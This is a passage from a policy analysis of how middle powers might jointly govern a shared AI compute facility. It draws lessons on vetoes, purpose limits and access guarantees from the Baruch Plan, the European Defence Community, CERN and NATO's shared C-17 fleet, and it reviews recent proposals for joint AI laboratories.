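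Reducing one of the two fears can also increase the other. France's refusal in 1991 denied Iran supply, but for anyone worried about an Iranian bomb it was a safeguard against misuse. A rule that lets members stop each other's dangerous projects also lets them withhold each other's shares. The Treaty of Almelo avoids this problem by giving governments a veto over exports outside the three countries but not over fuel for their own reactors. That works for partners who trust each other's domestic programmes. It would be harder to apply to an AI facility, because a member could do serious damage with a model without exporting anything.

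The measures that raise *p* are mostly physical or legal. They include plants in several countries, a binding duty to deliver, a court that the host can't overrule and a reserve in neutral hands. A guaranteed access share like the one at EuroHPC still depends on the host to deliver. The EU's Court of Justice backs EuroHPC, whereas Iran had arbitration and the French courts, which froze Iran's money.

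Uranium in the form that enrichment plants use is easy to store for long periods, so a member can build up a stock while it is on good terms with its host, in case they later quarrel. Computing time cannot be stored, but a member with its own copy of a model's weights and enough chips to run the model would lose only future models if the host cut it off. A reserve of chips in a neutral country could help members without enough of their own, but like the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, it would probably be big enough only for emergencies.

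## The Baruch Plan and the European Defence Community: two refusals

States agreed to create all the bodies described so far, so those cases can't show which terms states find unacceptable. Two refusals provide some evidence of that. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. In 1954 France rejected the European Defence Community (EDC), which would have merged most of the armed forces of six countries.

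### What the atomic authority would have owned

In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee on atomic energy under Dean Acheson, a senior official. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the committee's technical advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came out in March.

The Baruch Plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and plants that made material for bombs, and do research on atomic weapons. States could operate research reactors and power stations under licence.

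The advisers thought inspection alone would not work. But if only the authority could lawfully do dangerous work, any state found doing it would be in obvious breach. The authority would also spread its plants over many countries, so that no state would hold most of them if the system broke down. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil. The advisers estimated that it would then need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other states time to react. They expected a seizure to lead to war, but left punishment to politicians.

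### Why Baruch wanted to remove the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, kept the authority but changed its terms. Mining executives had objected to international ownership, so the authority would instead have "dominion" over raw materials, and the form of control would vary from place to place. The bigger change was that states that broke the rules would face certain punishment and could not use a veto to escape it.

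Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union, as one of the five, could have blocked penalties against itself or an ally. Baruch argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Wu (1972), in a study for the US Congress also called *The Baruch Plan*, recounts that the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed adding penalties, which they considered unworkable. Baruch insisted on them, and Truman agreed. A year earlier, the United States had itself wanted a veto in the Security Council, because it would not let an international body send American troops to war without its consent.

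The change probably gained the United States very little. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the only real penalty for a great power was the threat of war, and a veto in the Council would not have stopped other states from fighting. The change also made it harder to win support for the plan. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the clause as "unrealistic".

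### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons. States would destroy their existing bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws. A committee would work out how to check compliance, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm before an inspection system existed.

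The Soviet position later softened a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control body decide some matters by majority vote. But it would accept only periodic inspections of declared sites, and it offered almost nothing on how to find secret ones.

The commission adopted its first report, based largely on the American plan, on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted for it, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper report of the meeting (Kihss, 1946). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August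 1949.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Soviet delegates complained loudly about losing the veto, and Gromyko did so again at the December vote. But if this had been the main obstacle, they could have accepted the rest of the plan and bargained over punishment. Instead, Gromyko rejected every part of it and called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Wu cites another historian, Bechhoefer, who held that Baruch's stance let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Wu also blames Baruch for not exploring the 1947 offer of majority votes, although by Wu's own account Baruch had resigned after the December vote.

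Inspection was a more serious problem. The plan would have brought foreign managers and inspectors into a very secretive country, where they might have found military weaknesses or targets. The concession of November 1946 suggests that Stalin could accept some inspection, at least on paper, as long as the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council overseeing it.

The order of the steps probably mattered at least as much. The United States promised to give up its bombs once safeguards were working, but never said exactly when that would be. In July 1946 it tested more bombs at Bikini, and Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. The Soviet Union, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe the plan, would have had to start by revealing its uranium resources. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned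 the process after the early stages and lost little.

The commission's report also proposed that the commission decide when each stage was complete. The timing of American disarmament would therefore have depended partly on a body that had just backed the American plan by ten votes to none. In the test for joining, this makes *L*, the expected loss from being outvoted, very large for the Soviet Union.

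The Soviet Union also had a bomb programme, which Stalin had made urgent in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's cables to show that Soviet leaders followed the talks closely, but he warns that this doesn't mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. This is a participant's late recollection, but it fits the timing of the Soviet programme.

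Even so, the programme doesn't prove that Stalin would have refused every deal, since a government that expected the talks to fail would also have wanted a bomb. The United States never tested this by offering a firm date for its own disarmament. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They also think the American government had lost hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating only for propaganda.

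The Soviet Union's alternative to joining was thus to build its own bomb, which it had 38 months after Baruch spoke. American estimates had ranged from 5 to 25 years. Wu suggests these estimates encouraged the United States to think it could insist on its own terms. The founder of a shared AI body could make the same mistake if it underestimated how quickly others could manage without it.

Keeping the veto over punishment would probably not have changed the Soviet answer, because the foreign inspectors and the American head start would have remained. A veto over all the authority's decisions would have appealed more to the Soviet Union, but it would also have let the Soviets block the inspections meant to reassure the United States. The United States would then have had little reason to sign.

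### A European army with partial vetoes

France's refusal is a closer parallel for a shared AI facility, because France was dealing with friendly governments and had proposed the plan itself. The Korean War had made West German rearmament seem more urgent. The historian Mourlon-Druol recounts that in October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include Germans, so that West Germany would supply soldiers without having a separate army. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the EDC treaty in May 1952.

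The U.S. Senate's *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952), an English translation, sets out how the army would have worked. Members could keep national forces only for a few purposes, such as defending overseas territories, carrying out certain international missions and guarding the head of state. Their other troops would join a common force with one uniform and one budget. Each basic army unit, with about 13,000 men in peacetime, would come from a single country, but the larger corps would normally mix nationalities. A nine-member Commissariat, which could not take instructions from governments, would run the force. In wartime, NATO's supreme commander would take charge of most of it.

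A Council with one minister from each country supervised the Commissariat. Its voting rules varied with the subject:

| Decision | Votes needed in the Council | Could France block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and structure of the forces | Unanimity | Yes |
| Total budget and each member's contribution | Unanimity | Yes |
| Admission of new members | Unanimity | Yes |
| How to divide up the spending | Two-thirds majority | No |
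| Arms programmes lasting several years | Two-thirds majority | No |
| Matters with no special rule | Simple majority | No |

Four of the six states made a simple majority. If they split three against three, the side that supplied at least two thirds of the money and troops won. During the build-up of the forces, the treaty replaced actual contributions with fixed weights of 3 each for France, West Germany and Italy, 2 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 1 for Luxembourg. It also lowered the threshold for breaking a tie to nine fourteenths, exactly the combined weight of the three largest members, so they could outvote the three smallest.

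France therefore kept a veto over the biggest questions, including how many soldiers Germany could contribute. It had much less control over its own troops. If an emergency broke out in a French colony, France could take back some of its soldiers only if NATO's supreme commander agreed. This worried France, which was at war in Indochina. As with Iran's uranium, a stronger veto would not have solved the problem.

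The treaty also barred members from producing or researching war material, including atomic weapons, without a licence from the Commissariat. The Commissariat had to license production for forces that stayed national, but it could check that production didn't exceed those forces' needs. Under the EDC, France would have needed a licence for the programme that led to its first atomic test in 1960.

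### The French vote of August 1954

By the summer of 1954, four of France's five partners had ratified the treaty and Italy was ready to do so. The French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, asked the five to accept a protocol that would leave more power with national governments. They refused, and he then declined to make ratification a vote of confidence in his government, as CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* recounts.

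On 30 August the National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended the debate and defeated the treaty. The prime minister and his cabinet abstained.

The objections went beyond voting rules. A legal commentary, *Treaty Establishing the European Defense Community* (1953), had already listed fear of Germany, the war in Indochina, loss of sovereignty, economic difficulties and a dispute with Germany over the Saar region. It also mentioned the wish for a closer British role. Édouard Herriot, the main speaker against the treaty, said the lack of a British commitment was reason enough to reject it, according to Time's *The Assassination*. He also complained that Germany could leave the community but France could not. The treaty was meant to last 50 years, and its main text gives no member a right to leave.

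A wider veto might have changed the result. The motion would have failed if 28 deputies had switched sides. According to an August 1954 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, the other five governments asked Mendès France whether the full protocol would win a majority. He said he thought so, and promised to stake his government's survival on it. He was bargaining and had reason to sound confident. But the protocol would have brought the government's active support as well as a weaker treaty, and together these could plausibly have changed 28 votes.

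### What France could do instead

France's alternative to the Defence Community was available immediately, because France already had an army and belonged to NATO. The remaining problem was German rearmament, which France's allies settled within months. At the end of December 1954 the French Assembly approved bringing West Germany into NATO's defences, as *France Says Yes* (1955), a British Movietone News newsreel, reported. West Germany joined the alliance in May 1955.

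Under this arrangement France kept its own army and its veto in NATO, but it had to accept a separate West German army, which Pleven's plan had been designed to prevent. The Assembly accepted one just four months later, which suggests that many deputies cared more about keeping control of French forces, or about having Britain and the United States closely involved, than about merging the German army with others.

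A middle power offered a place in a shared AI facility could refuse and buy access to foreign models instead, which is the closest equivalent to France relying on NATO after rejecting the European Defence Community. It could also build a national training cluster, which would be slower and more like the Soviet Union building its own bomb after rejecting the Baruch Plan.

Both rejected plans would also have left states with little national capability to fall back on. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb programme, and France most of its separate army. By contrast, EuroHPC's members can build their own supercomputers, and Intelsat's could run separate satellites for national security. This difference may explain the refusals better than the voting rules do, although armies and atomic bombs also matter more to a state's survival than telephone calls. Even if every member had a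 veto, an AI body that banned its members from training large models at home would probably face much stronger resistance than one that only pooled some of their chips.

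## CERN and the shared C-17 fleet: two substitutes for a veto over use

CERN, the particle physics laboratory at Geneva, and the Strategic Airlift Capability, a fleet of three C-17 cargo aircraft in Hungary, let groups of states share equipment that most of them would not buy alone. No member of either body can veto the others' ordinary use of it. Members keep their national capabilities, which the Baruch Plan and the European Defence Community would have restricted. CERN's founders made the lack of a veto acceptable by ruling out the most sensitive uses from the start. The airlift partners did so by giving each state its own flying hours to use as it liked.

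### How CERN's members vote and pay

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, each member state has one vote in the governing Council, however much it pays. Every three years the Council sets a scale of contributions based on each state's average national income over the latest three years with available figures.

| Decision | Votes needed | Can one state block it? |
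|---|---|---|
| Matters with no special rule | Majority of the states voting | No |
| Budget for each programme | Two thirds of the states voting | No |
| New programmes, contribution scale, choice of director-general | Two thirds of all members | No |
| Changing an agreed cap on a state's share of a programme's cost | Two thirds of all members, with no participant against | Yes, if it takes part in the programme |
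| Admitting new members | Unanimity | Yes |
| Amending the convention | Written acceptance by every member | Yes |

The large payers have no extra votes, but they have some protection. The convention could take effect only once the states that had ratified it covered at least 75% of the contributions, so a few large payers could have stopped it at the start. States must take part in at least one basic programme, but they choose which programmes to join, pay only for those, and generally can't vote on how the others are run. When a decision about a programme needs two thirds of all members, it also needs two thirds of the programme's participants, so states outside the programme can't impose costs on those paying for it.

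### What the purpose limit removes

The convention limits CERN to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character" and lists what that includes, mainly particle accelerators, cosmic rays, theory and the training of scientists. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available.

Under this clause, the Council can't approve weapons research by any majority, because every member would first have to accept an amendment. Each state therefore has a permanent veto over changing the laboratory's purpose, and even a government worried about weapons research doesn't need one over each new experiment. Members can still lose votes about money and machines, but *L*, the expected loss from being outvoted, doesn't include the uses they would find intolerable. *D*, the loss when others block useful work, is also small, since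 no single state can block an experiment. If members disagree about what the clause means and the Council can't settle it, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method.

Because CERN must publish its results, no member can be cut off from work it paid for. Publication probably also makes the ban on military work easier to enforce, since a secret weapons project would stand out in a laboratory where everyone else publishes. The ban applies only to CERN. Members can do military research at home, and they may withhold any information whose release they think would harm their security.

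### Twelve members and three aircraft

The Strategic Airlift Capability (SAC) grew out of talks in 2006 among governments that sometimes needed to fly vehicles or helicopters over long distances. Three Boeing C-17s arrived in 2009 at Pápa air base in Hungary, where the multinational Heavy Airlift Wing operates them. SAC's twelve members are the United States, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovenia. NATO's *Strategic airlift*, updated in July 2026, lists the same members and number of aircraft.

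The founding memorandum took effect in September 2008. The Bulgarian text of its first amendment, *Първо изменение на Меморандум за разбирателство*, lists each member's annual hours and share of the costs. The table converts some of these shares into planned payments in 2007 dollars.

| Member | Flying hours a year | Share of purchase costs, $ million | Yearly running costs, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
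| United States | 1,000 | 361 (including one aircraft it supplied) | 42.1 |
| Sweden | 550 | 184 | 23.1 |
| Netherlands | 500 | 167 | 21.0 |
| Norway | 400 | 134 | 16.8 |
| Poland | 150 | 50 | 6.3 |
| Estonia | 45 | 15 | 1.9 |

The twelve shares add up to 3,165 hours. The memorandum was to take effect only once members had committed to at least 3,500, according to a 2008 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Czechia, Italy and Latvia then decided not to join. The others went ahead and turned the missing 335 hours into a reserve. Each member can draw on it in proportion to its share if it pays the flights' variable costs.

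### Flying without the others' consent

The fleet's legal documents separate owning the aircraft from flying them. NATO set up a body to buy and maintain them. Each state had one vote on its board, and every decision had to be unanimous. The body's charter, reprinted in Vlada Republike Slovenije's *Uredba o ratifikaciji Ustanovne listine Organizacije zveze Nato za upravljanje zračnega prevoza* (2008), the Slovenian government's ratification decree, excludes operating the aircraft from the body's scope. A member could therefore veto a budget or a purchase but couldn't use its seat on the board to stop a flight. (Another NATO agency took over the body's work in 2012.) NATO's *New step in the Strategic Airlift Capability project* (2008) describes the aircraft's purpose as meeting members' national airlift requirements, including NATO and EU missions.

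Programme officials were more explicit. According to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Government decision on strategic transport aircraft* (2008), NATO has no control over how Sweden uses its 550 hours. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Team Airlift* (2009), the wing's first commander says members can use their hours "as they see fit", though he still had to judge each mission safe for the crew and aircraft. The chairman of the steering board says the programme would fail if missions needed unanimous agreement. In the magazine's *C-17s in Hungary* (2011), his successor says no member can veto a mission.

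A member that dislikes a mission can keep its own people off it. Some governments list places where their crews may not go, and the commander can't order anyone to support a flight that their government hasn't approved. The wing had only about 140 people in 2011, so several large members could perhaps ground a mission by refusing at once. But the wing was flying to Afghanistan once or twice a week at the time, even though some members took no part in that war.

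Scheduling seems to cause more trouble than politics. Members plan the flights at regular meetings, and if two requests clash and nobody gives way, the wing commander decides. By 2011 the commander had never had to do this. But the Netherlands got 296 flight hours in 2010 instead of the 356 it had expected, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer. Permits to fly over other countries sometimes came late, and the aircraft weren't always free when the Dutch needed them. The fleet was still new, but the 17% shortfall shows that a member may not get all its hours even when nobody disputes its right to them.

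### What Estonia pays for 45 hours

The programme budgeted $249 million for each C-17, nearly 17 times Estonia's share of the purchase costs. Estonia pays about $55,000 per flying hour when that share is spread over the 26 years of operation in the budget and running costs are added. If it bought its own C-17 and flew it 45 hours a year over the same period, the purchase price would come to about $213,000 per hour, before fuel, crews or maintenance.

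Sweden is a less clear case, because it needed more than half an aircraft's annual hours. It considered buying two C-17s, which would have cost about $498 million, or 2.7 times its share of the joint purchase. Two aircraft would have flown far more than 550 hours, but Sweden would have had to pay for the extra capacity even if it didn't need it.

For many members, the realistic alternative to the shared fleet was hiring aircraft. The Tweede Kamer papers show that the Dutch defence ministry spent between €16 million and €47 million a year on this from 2004 to 2007. It wanted to join the shared fleet partly because membership guaranteed capacity. Nine NATO countries still hire large Antonov aircraft under a contract that gives them a quota of hours. In May 2022 the parties had to amend the contract because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had affected the availability and maintenance of the Antonovs.

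SAC members accept a long commitment in return for the low price. The memorandum runs until 2038, according to Jennings in *SAC to decide on extending Heavy Airlift Wing*. Sweden's Green Party complained in a parliamentary motion that the government was tying up resources for decades without explaining why it needed so many hours. Under the original charter, a state that wanted to leave had to agree on terms with those that stayed.

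An AI facility could work with shorter commitments because its chips would be out of date within a few years. Members would have to decide regularly whether to pay for new ones, and a dissatisfied member could leave then without losing much of its investment.

### Can anyone check a purpose limit on an AI model?

Several proposals for joint AI laboratories use CERN's name, but CERN's purpose clause would be hard to copy. The clause restricts what the laboratory works on but not what others do with the results. An AI facility could still adopt a similar rule by refusing jobs from defence ministries and banning training data about weapons. Its operators could check compliance reasonably well, because they would know who submitted each job and could inspect the data and test the finished model.

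Once members take home copies of the weights, an army could adapt a general-purpose model for military use on a much smaller national cluster. A neutral member would then have helped pay for a military system, even though the facility had complied with its purpose clause.

One remedy is to restrict what members do with their copies at home. Other members would then need to inspect national data centres, including those of defence ministries. Few governments would welcome such inspections, even by friendly states.

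The other remedy is to keep the weights at the facility and let members use the model through an interface, so that the operators can record requests. The operators might notice someone planning an air strike, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a request to translate a document, fix software or schedule lorries came from an army, especially if a civilian ministry passed it on. Members would also lose the copy of the weights that protects them if the host cuts them off. The tighter check lowers *L*, but it also lowers *p*, the chance that a member receives what it paid for.

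If the facility adopted CERN's duty to publish and released a model's weights, outsiders could examine its work more easily, but every army with enough hardware could also run the model. The facility could instead publish its safety tests and a description of the training data. This would expose some breaches without releasing the model, but members would still have to trust that the description was complete.

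A narrower purpose would be easier to check. The members could agree to train only weather models, say, or models for designing medicines (though some of those would be sensitive too). But then the body would no longer produce the general-purpose model that many of them want. In the invented example from the start, membership is worth 40 and the outside option 30. If a strict purpose limit cuts *L* from 10 to 2 but also cuts the value of the access share from 100 to 80, then at *p* = 0.9 the state gets 72 − 40 − 2 = 30. That equals its outside option, so it no longer gains anything by joining.

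### Whether particle physics was an easy case

One objection is that CERN's members gave up very little. Particle physics had little commercial or military value, so governments could easily promise to publish the results and exclude military work. Frontier AI models have great commercial and military value, and a state that hopes to use them for defence would give up something important by accepting the same terms.

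But CERN's low military value was partly a result of how its founders defined its work. In 1953 the atomic bomb was only eight years old, and governments treated nuclear research as highly sensitive. The convention shows some of this caution, since it lets members withhold information on security grounds and requires unanimity to admit new states. Its list of permitted work includes accelerators but no reactors or enrichment plants. The founders chose a part of nuclear physics that they could share and left the rest to national programmes.

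This reply is stronger on the historical point than on the practical one. The founders could separate the safer work because it didn't use the machines that made material for bombs. AI developers can use the same chips, and often the same model, for medical research and for cyberattacks. Commercially valuable work is also harder to exclude. If a facility published everything, a member with a strong AI company would be paying to help that company's competitors.

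The division might still work for research on how to test and monitor AI models, where members gain if others copy the results. But some of that work needs access to frontier models, so a laboratory limited to safety research might depend on companies or governments that have them.

### Reserved hours when one run needs the whole machine

Reserved hours avoid the problem of defining military use, because each member decides for itself how to use its share. EuroHPC already divides its computing time in proportion to payment, and for small jobs this works much like the division of flight hours. Reserved hours do little to reassure a state that fears what the others will do with theirs. SAC's members could tolerate flights to a war they had stayed out of, since those flights posed little danger to them. The steering board's chairman said in 2011 that a shared fighter fleet would be harder to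 set up, because the members would have to agree on who could order an attack. Training a model that is good at cyberattacks seems more like sharing fighters than sharing transport aircraft.

A compute body could copy the wing commander's safety check by letting its director refuse training runs that fail published tests. But the director would then hold something close to a veto, because whether a model is too dangerous to train is partly a political question, and a broader one than whether a flight is safe for its crew.

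A separate difficulty is that a frontier training run may need every chip at once, whereas three C-17s can fly for three different members on the same day. In the earlier example, ten equal members share a site of 760,000 H100 equivalents. If they divide the chips, each has 76,000 all year and none can use the whole site. If they take turns, each has the whole site for 36.5 days a year. A 90-day run on the whole site would then use up about two and a half years of one member's turns and leave the other nine with no computing time while it lasted.

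SAC members can trade flying hours, according to USAFE's *NATO forces a step closer to attaining C-17s*. Members of a compute body could similarly lend each other computing hours. Three states could pool most of a year's hours for one 90-day run, borrowing from other members and returning the hours later. The lenders would want more hours back than they lent, because chips currently improve 1.6-fold a year and an hour returned a year later would be worth much less against newer rivals. They would also need somewhere else to run their public services in the meantime.

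Splitting the machine would be more practical. Suppose the members reserve 40% of the chips for national use and keep 60% for joint runs. Each member then has 30,400 chips all year, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three months without anyone else's approval. A joint run that would take 90 days on the full machine takes 150 days on the remaining 456,000 chips, if speed is proportional to the number of chips.

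For the joint part, the members could borrow CERN's rule that states choose which programmes to join. A state that declined to join a run would take back its 45,600 chips, a tenth of the joint total, and use them for something else. One refusal would lengthen the run from 150 days to 167, and three would lengthen it to 214. An objector could thus avoid contributing to a model it disliked, but it would need many allies to make the run impractical.

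## Proposals for a partnership of middle powers

Researchers have proposed several plans for middle powers to build advanced AI models together. No member would be as dominant as the United States was in Intelsat, so none could dictate the terms. Three of the main plans came out in 2025, and only one describes how members would vote.

### Three designs from 2025

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a public research institution for Europe and a few close partners. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues instead for a company that would join up existing national laboratories and AI firms and sell their models worldwide. The Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, the source of the earlier cost projections, calls for a partnership of middle powers, which it terms "bridge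 powers", but leaves much of the design to the founders.

| | Building CERN for AI | Airbus for AI | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and others | Not listed |
| Cost | €30–35 billion over three years | No total | No total |
| Sites | A central hub, several computing sites and partner institutions | Existing national laboratories and local data centres | A few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, plus linked data centres |
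| Who decides | National representatives on strategy, an executive director on daily business | Company managers, on commercial grounds | Appointed managers, overseen by member states |
| Voting | Partly weighted by investment, with a weighted supermajority for major decisions | No rule | No rule |
| National veto | None proposed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Finished models | Open release, licensing or access through the institution, depending on risk | Each national body owns and runs its own adapted version | Founders decide |

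Under the proposal in *Building CERN for AI*, a large funder might still get a veto, depending on the share of votes needed to pass a decision and how far votes follow investment. Suppose there are 33 members, half the votes are split equally and half follow investment, and Germany pays a quarter of the bill. Germany then has 14% of the votes and can block a decision alone only if the threshold is above 86%. If all the votes followed investment, it would have 25% and could block alone at any threshold above 75%.

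The same board would approve major model releases, so it could approve one over a government's objection. The plan also suggests expelling members in extreme cases, including for deliberately obstructing the institution's mission, so a government would have to be careful about how it resisted.

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting the institution up as an EU joint undertaking, like EuroHPC, which was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. This would save time, but they also want Britain, Canada and Switzerland to be full members, and EuroHPC's participants from outside the EU have no vote on the gigafactory programme. New statutes could give non-EU members a vote, but the EU's Council, where Canada has no seat, could later amend them.

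The proposed institution would restrict its finished models more tightly as they became more dangerous. It would publish the weights of its early models, license riskier ones to vetted companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own machines while selling access to them. Holding a model's weights protects members against being cut off, but they would lose that protection just when the models became most valuable, unless the founding agreement gave governments their own copies.

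Tan and colleagues would protect members by letting each own the version of the model it adapts. A Spanish or Japanese body would then keep its version even if it quarrelled with the others. Their plan starts with two to four laboratories and a prototype that ten people could build in three months using 100,000 chip-hours, about one seven-hundredth of what a training run of 10^26 operations needs. Starting this small postpones the difficult votes until the members have to pay for a large run together.

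Abecassis and colleagues want fast decisions and blame slow consensus procedures for holding back some earlier international projects. Yet they leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these options. This decision is among the most likely to divide the members. If the founders don't make it before signing, the members will have to make it later, under a voting rule that their memo doesn't specify.

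The memo also argues that a partnership would find it harder than a single state to withhold its models from everyone, because its members' interests differ. This is plausible, but it doesn't help a member that all the others want to cut off.

### Is a partnership the only acceptable choice?

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI:

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
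|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes, but several months behind, and suppliers can restrict access | No | Low initial cost, lasting dependence |
| Adopt open models | Further behind, and the gap could grow | Partly | Low direct cost |
| Back national champions | Behind, with fragmented efforts | Partly, and may need foreign owners | Expensive, with duplicated infrastructure |
| Form a partnership | Achievable with pooled resources and good choices | Yes, through shared governance and guaranteed access | Shared costs |

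They conclude that the first three involve "unacceptable trade-offs" and that only a partnership is viable. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they judge the existing options by their current faults and the partnership by what it might achieve. Guaranteed access, for example, depends on the host and on rules that nobody has written. The partnership would still depend on American chips.

The memo adapts its table from one in *Airbus for AI*, which has no row for a partnership of this kind. The closest row covers research consortia, including proposals for a CERN for AI. *Airbus for AI* rates these consortia as uncompetitive because they have the wrong incentives for making products and limited access to capital. Abecassis and colleagues would answer that their partnership has a sharper focus than a research consortium, but the two teams still disagree about whether something close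 to the recommended option can work.

Some of the memo's evidence is also out of date. The memo assumed that Europe would have five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but EuroHPC had not chosen any sites by early December 2026. The memo also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American laboratories, so it shows how many might be persuaded to return rather than how many are available.

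However, events have supported the warning about imported models. In June 2026, a US export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

In the earlier example, bought access was worth €3.7 billion a year and cost €1 billion, while the shared site yielded €620 million after its fee, before any losses from votes. If the supplier cut the service for one month every year, bought access would still yield about €2.4 billion after its cost. A lasting cutoff could therefore justify the partnership, but an occasional interruption wouldn't unless it did unusual damage, for instance by stopping hospital or military systems.

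Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models close to the best are good enough for the great majority of work in areas such as manufacturing, health care and shipping, with some military uses as exceptions. A state could also import closed models for ordinary work and keep a national or open model as a backup. The memo's table leaves out such combinations because it rates each strategy separately. Members of a partnership would also need a combination, because they would have to use somebody else's models until their own were ready.

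### Leicht's $500 billion estimate

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, takes the case for independence seriously and asks what it would cost. Leicht's answer is roughly $500 billion over four years, more than ten times as much per year as *Building CERN for AI* budgets for. The essay's individual estimates add up as follows:

| Item | $ billion over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
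| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new sites open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents that write code | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht warns that these numbers could be far off, and some look high. The data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's typical price of $30 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $150–180 billion, but Leicht adds a premium because the builders would be inexperienced and the chip market is tight. The staff budget includes $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at the stated pay of $5–8 million a year they would cost less than $5 billion. Even at Epoch AI's price, the total would be about $360–390 billion. Much of the computing would go to experiments and to AI agents working on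 research, not to final training runs.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes a cheaper route, an EU-led club that would share development costs and bet on new methods, such as AI that works in the physical world. Leicht considers such bets worthwhile as part of a portfolio but too risky as the main plan, because a leading company with more chips and researchers would probably find a better method first.

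Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea have useful skills and industries, but they rely on American security guarantees and might accept a separate American deal. If Washington refused to sell chips to the members, Leicht would have them threaten to withhold things that American chip companies need, such as the advanced chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Brookings thinks this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should avoid, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint without threats.

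Leicht sees little sense in a cheaper programme that stays a few months behind the leaders. If the United States withholds its best models, a follower can't see what to copy. If it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. This argument doesn't cover a temporary loss of access, which happened in June. A weaker model under national control could keep important services running during such a gap. Leicht grants that followers have some such uses, but wants governments to encourage them through ordinary economic policy instead of a joint project.

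Even so, Leicht doesn't expect governments to spend $500 billion on a speculative technical bet, and thinks negotiated access to American models is the best option for now.

### Alignment and Pax Silica

Chatham House describes deliberate alignment with the United States or China as the most coherent path for many middle powers. Its main example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy to negotiate access to American models and a large data centre. Alignment is fast, and the junior partner doesn't have to pay for frontier development. But it leaves that partner few options if the superpower's priorities change, and may exclude it from the rival bloc's technology. Chatham House therefore recommends written access guarantees and enough domestic expertise to leave the partnership if necessary.

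Chatham House also sees a place for shared projects among states that face common threats, trust each other and can enforce their agreements. A small group might manage this more easily than the whole EU, which Chatham House does not expect to reach the frontier.

Many likely partners have already joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs to AI. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists six of the ten countries named in *Airbus for AI* as members. The EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France.

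Membership of Pax Silica could make it harder for states to join a separate partnership. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft US State Department letter about members' obligations, which ruled out belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but it didn't name China, and the wording could also cover a partnership of American allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

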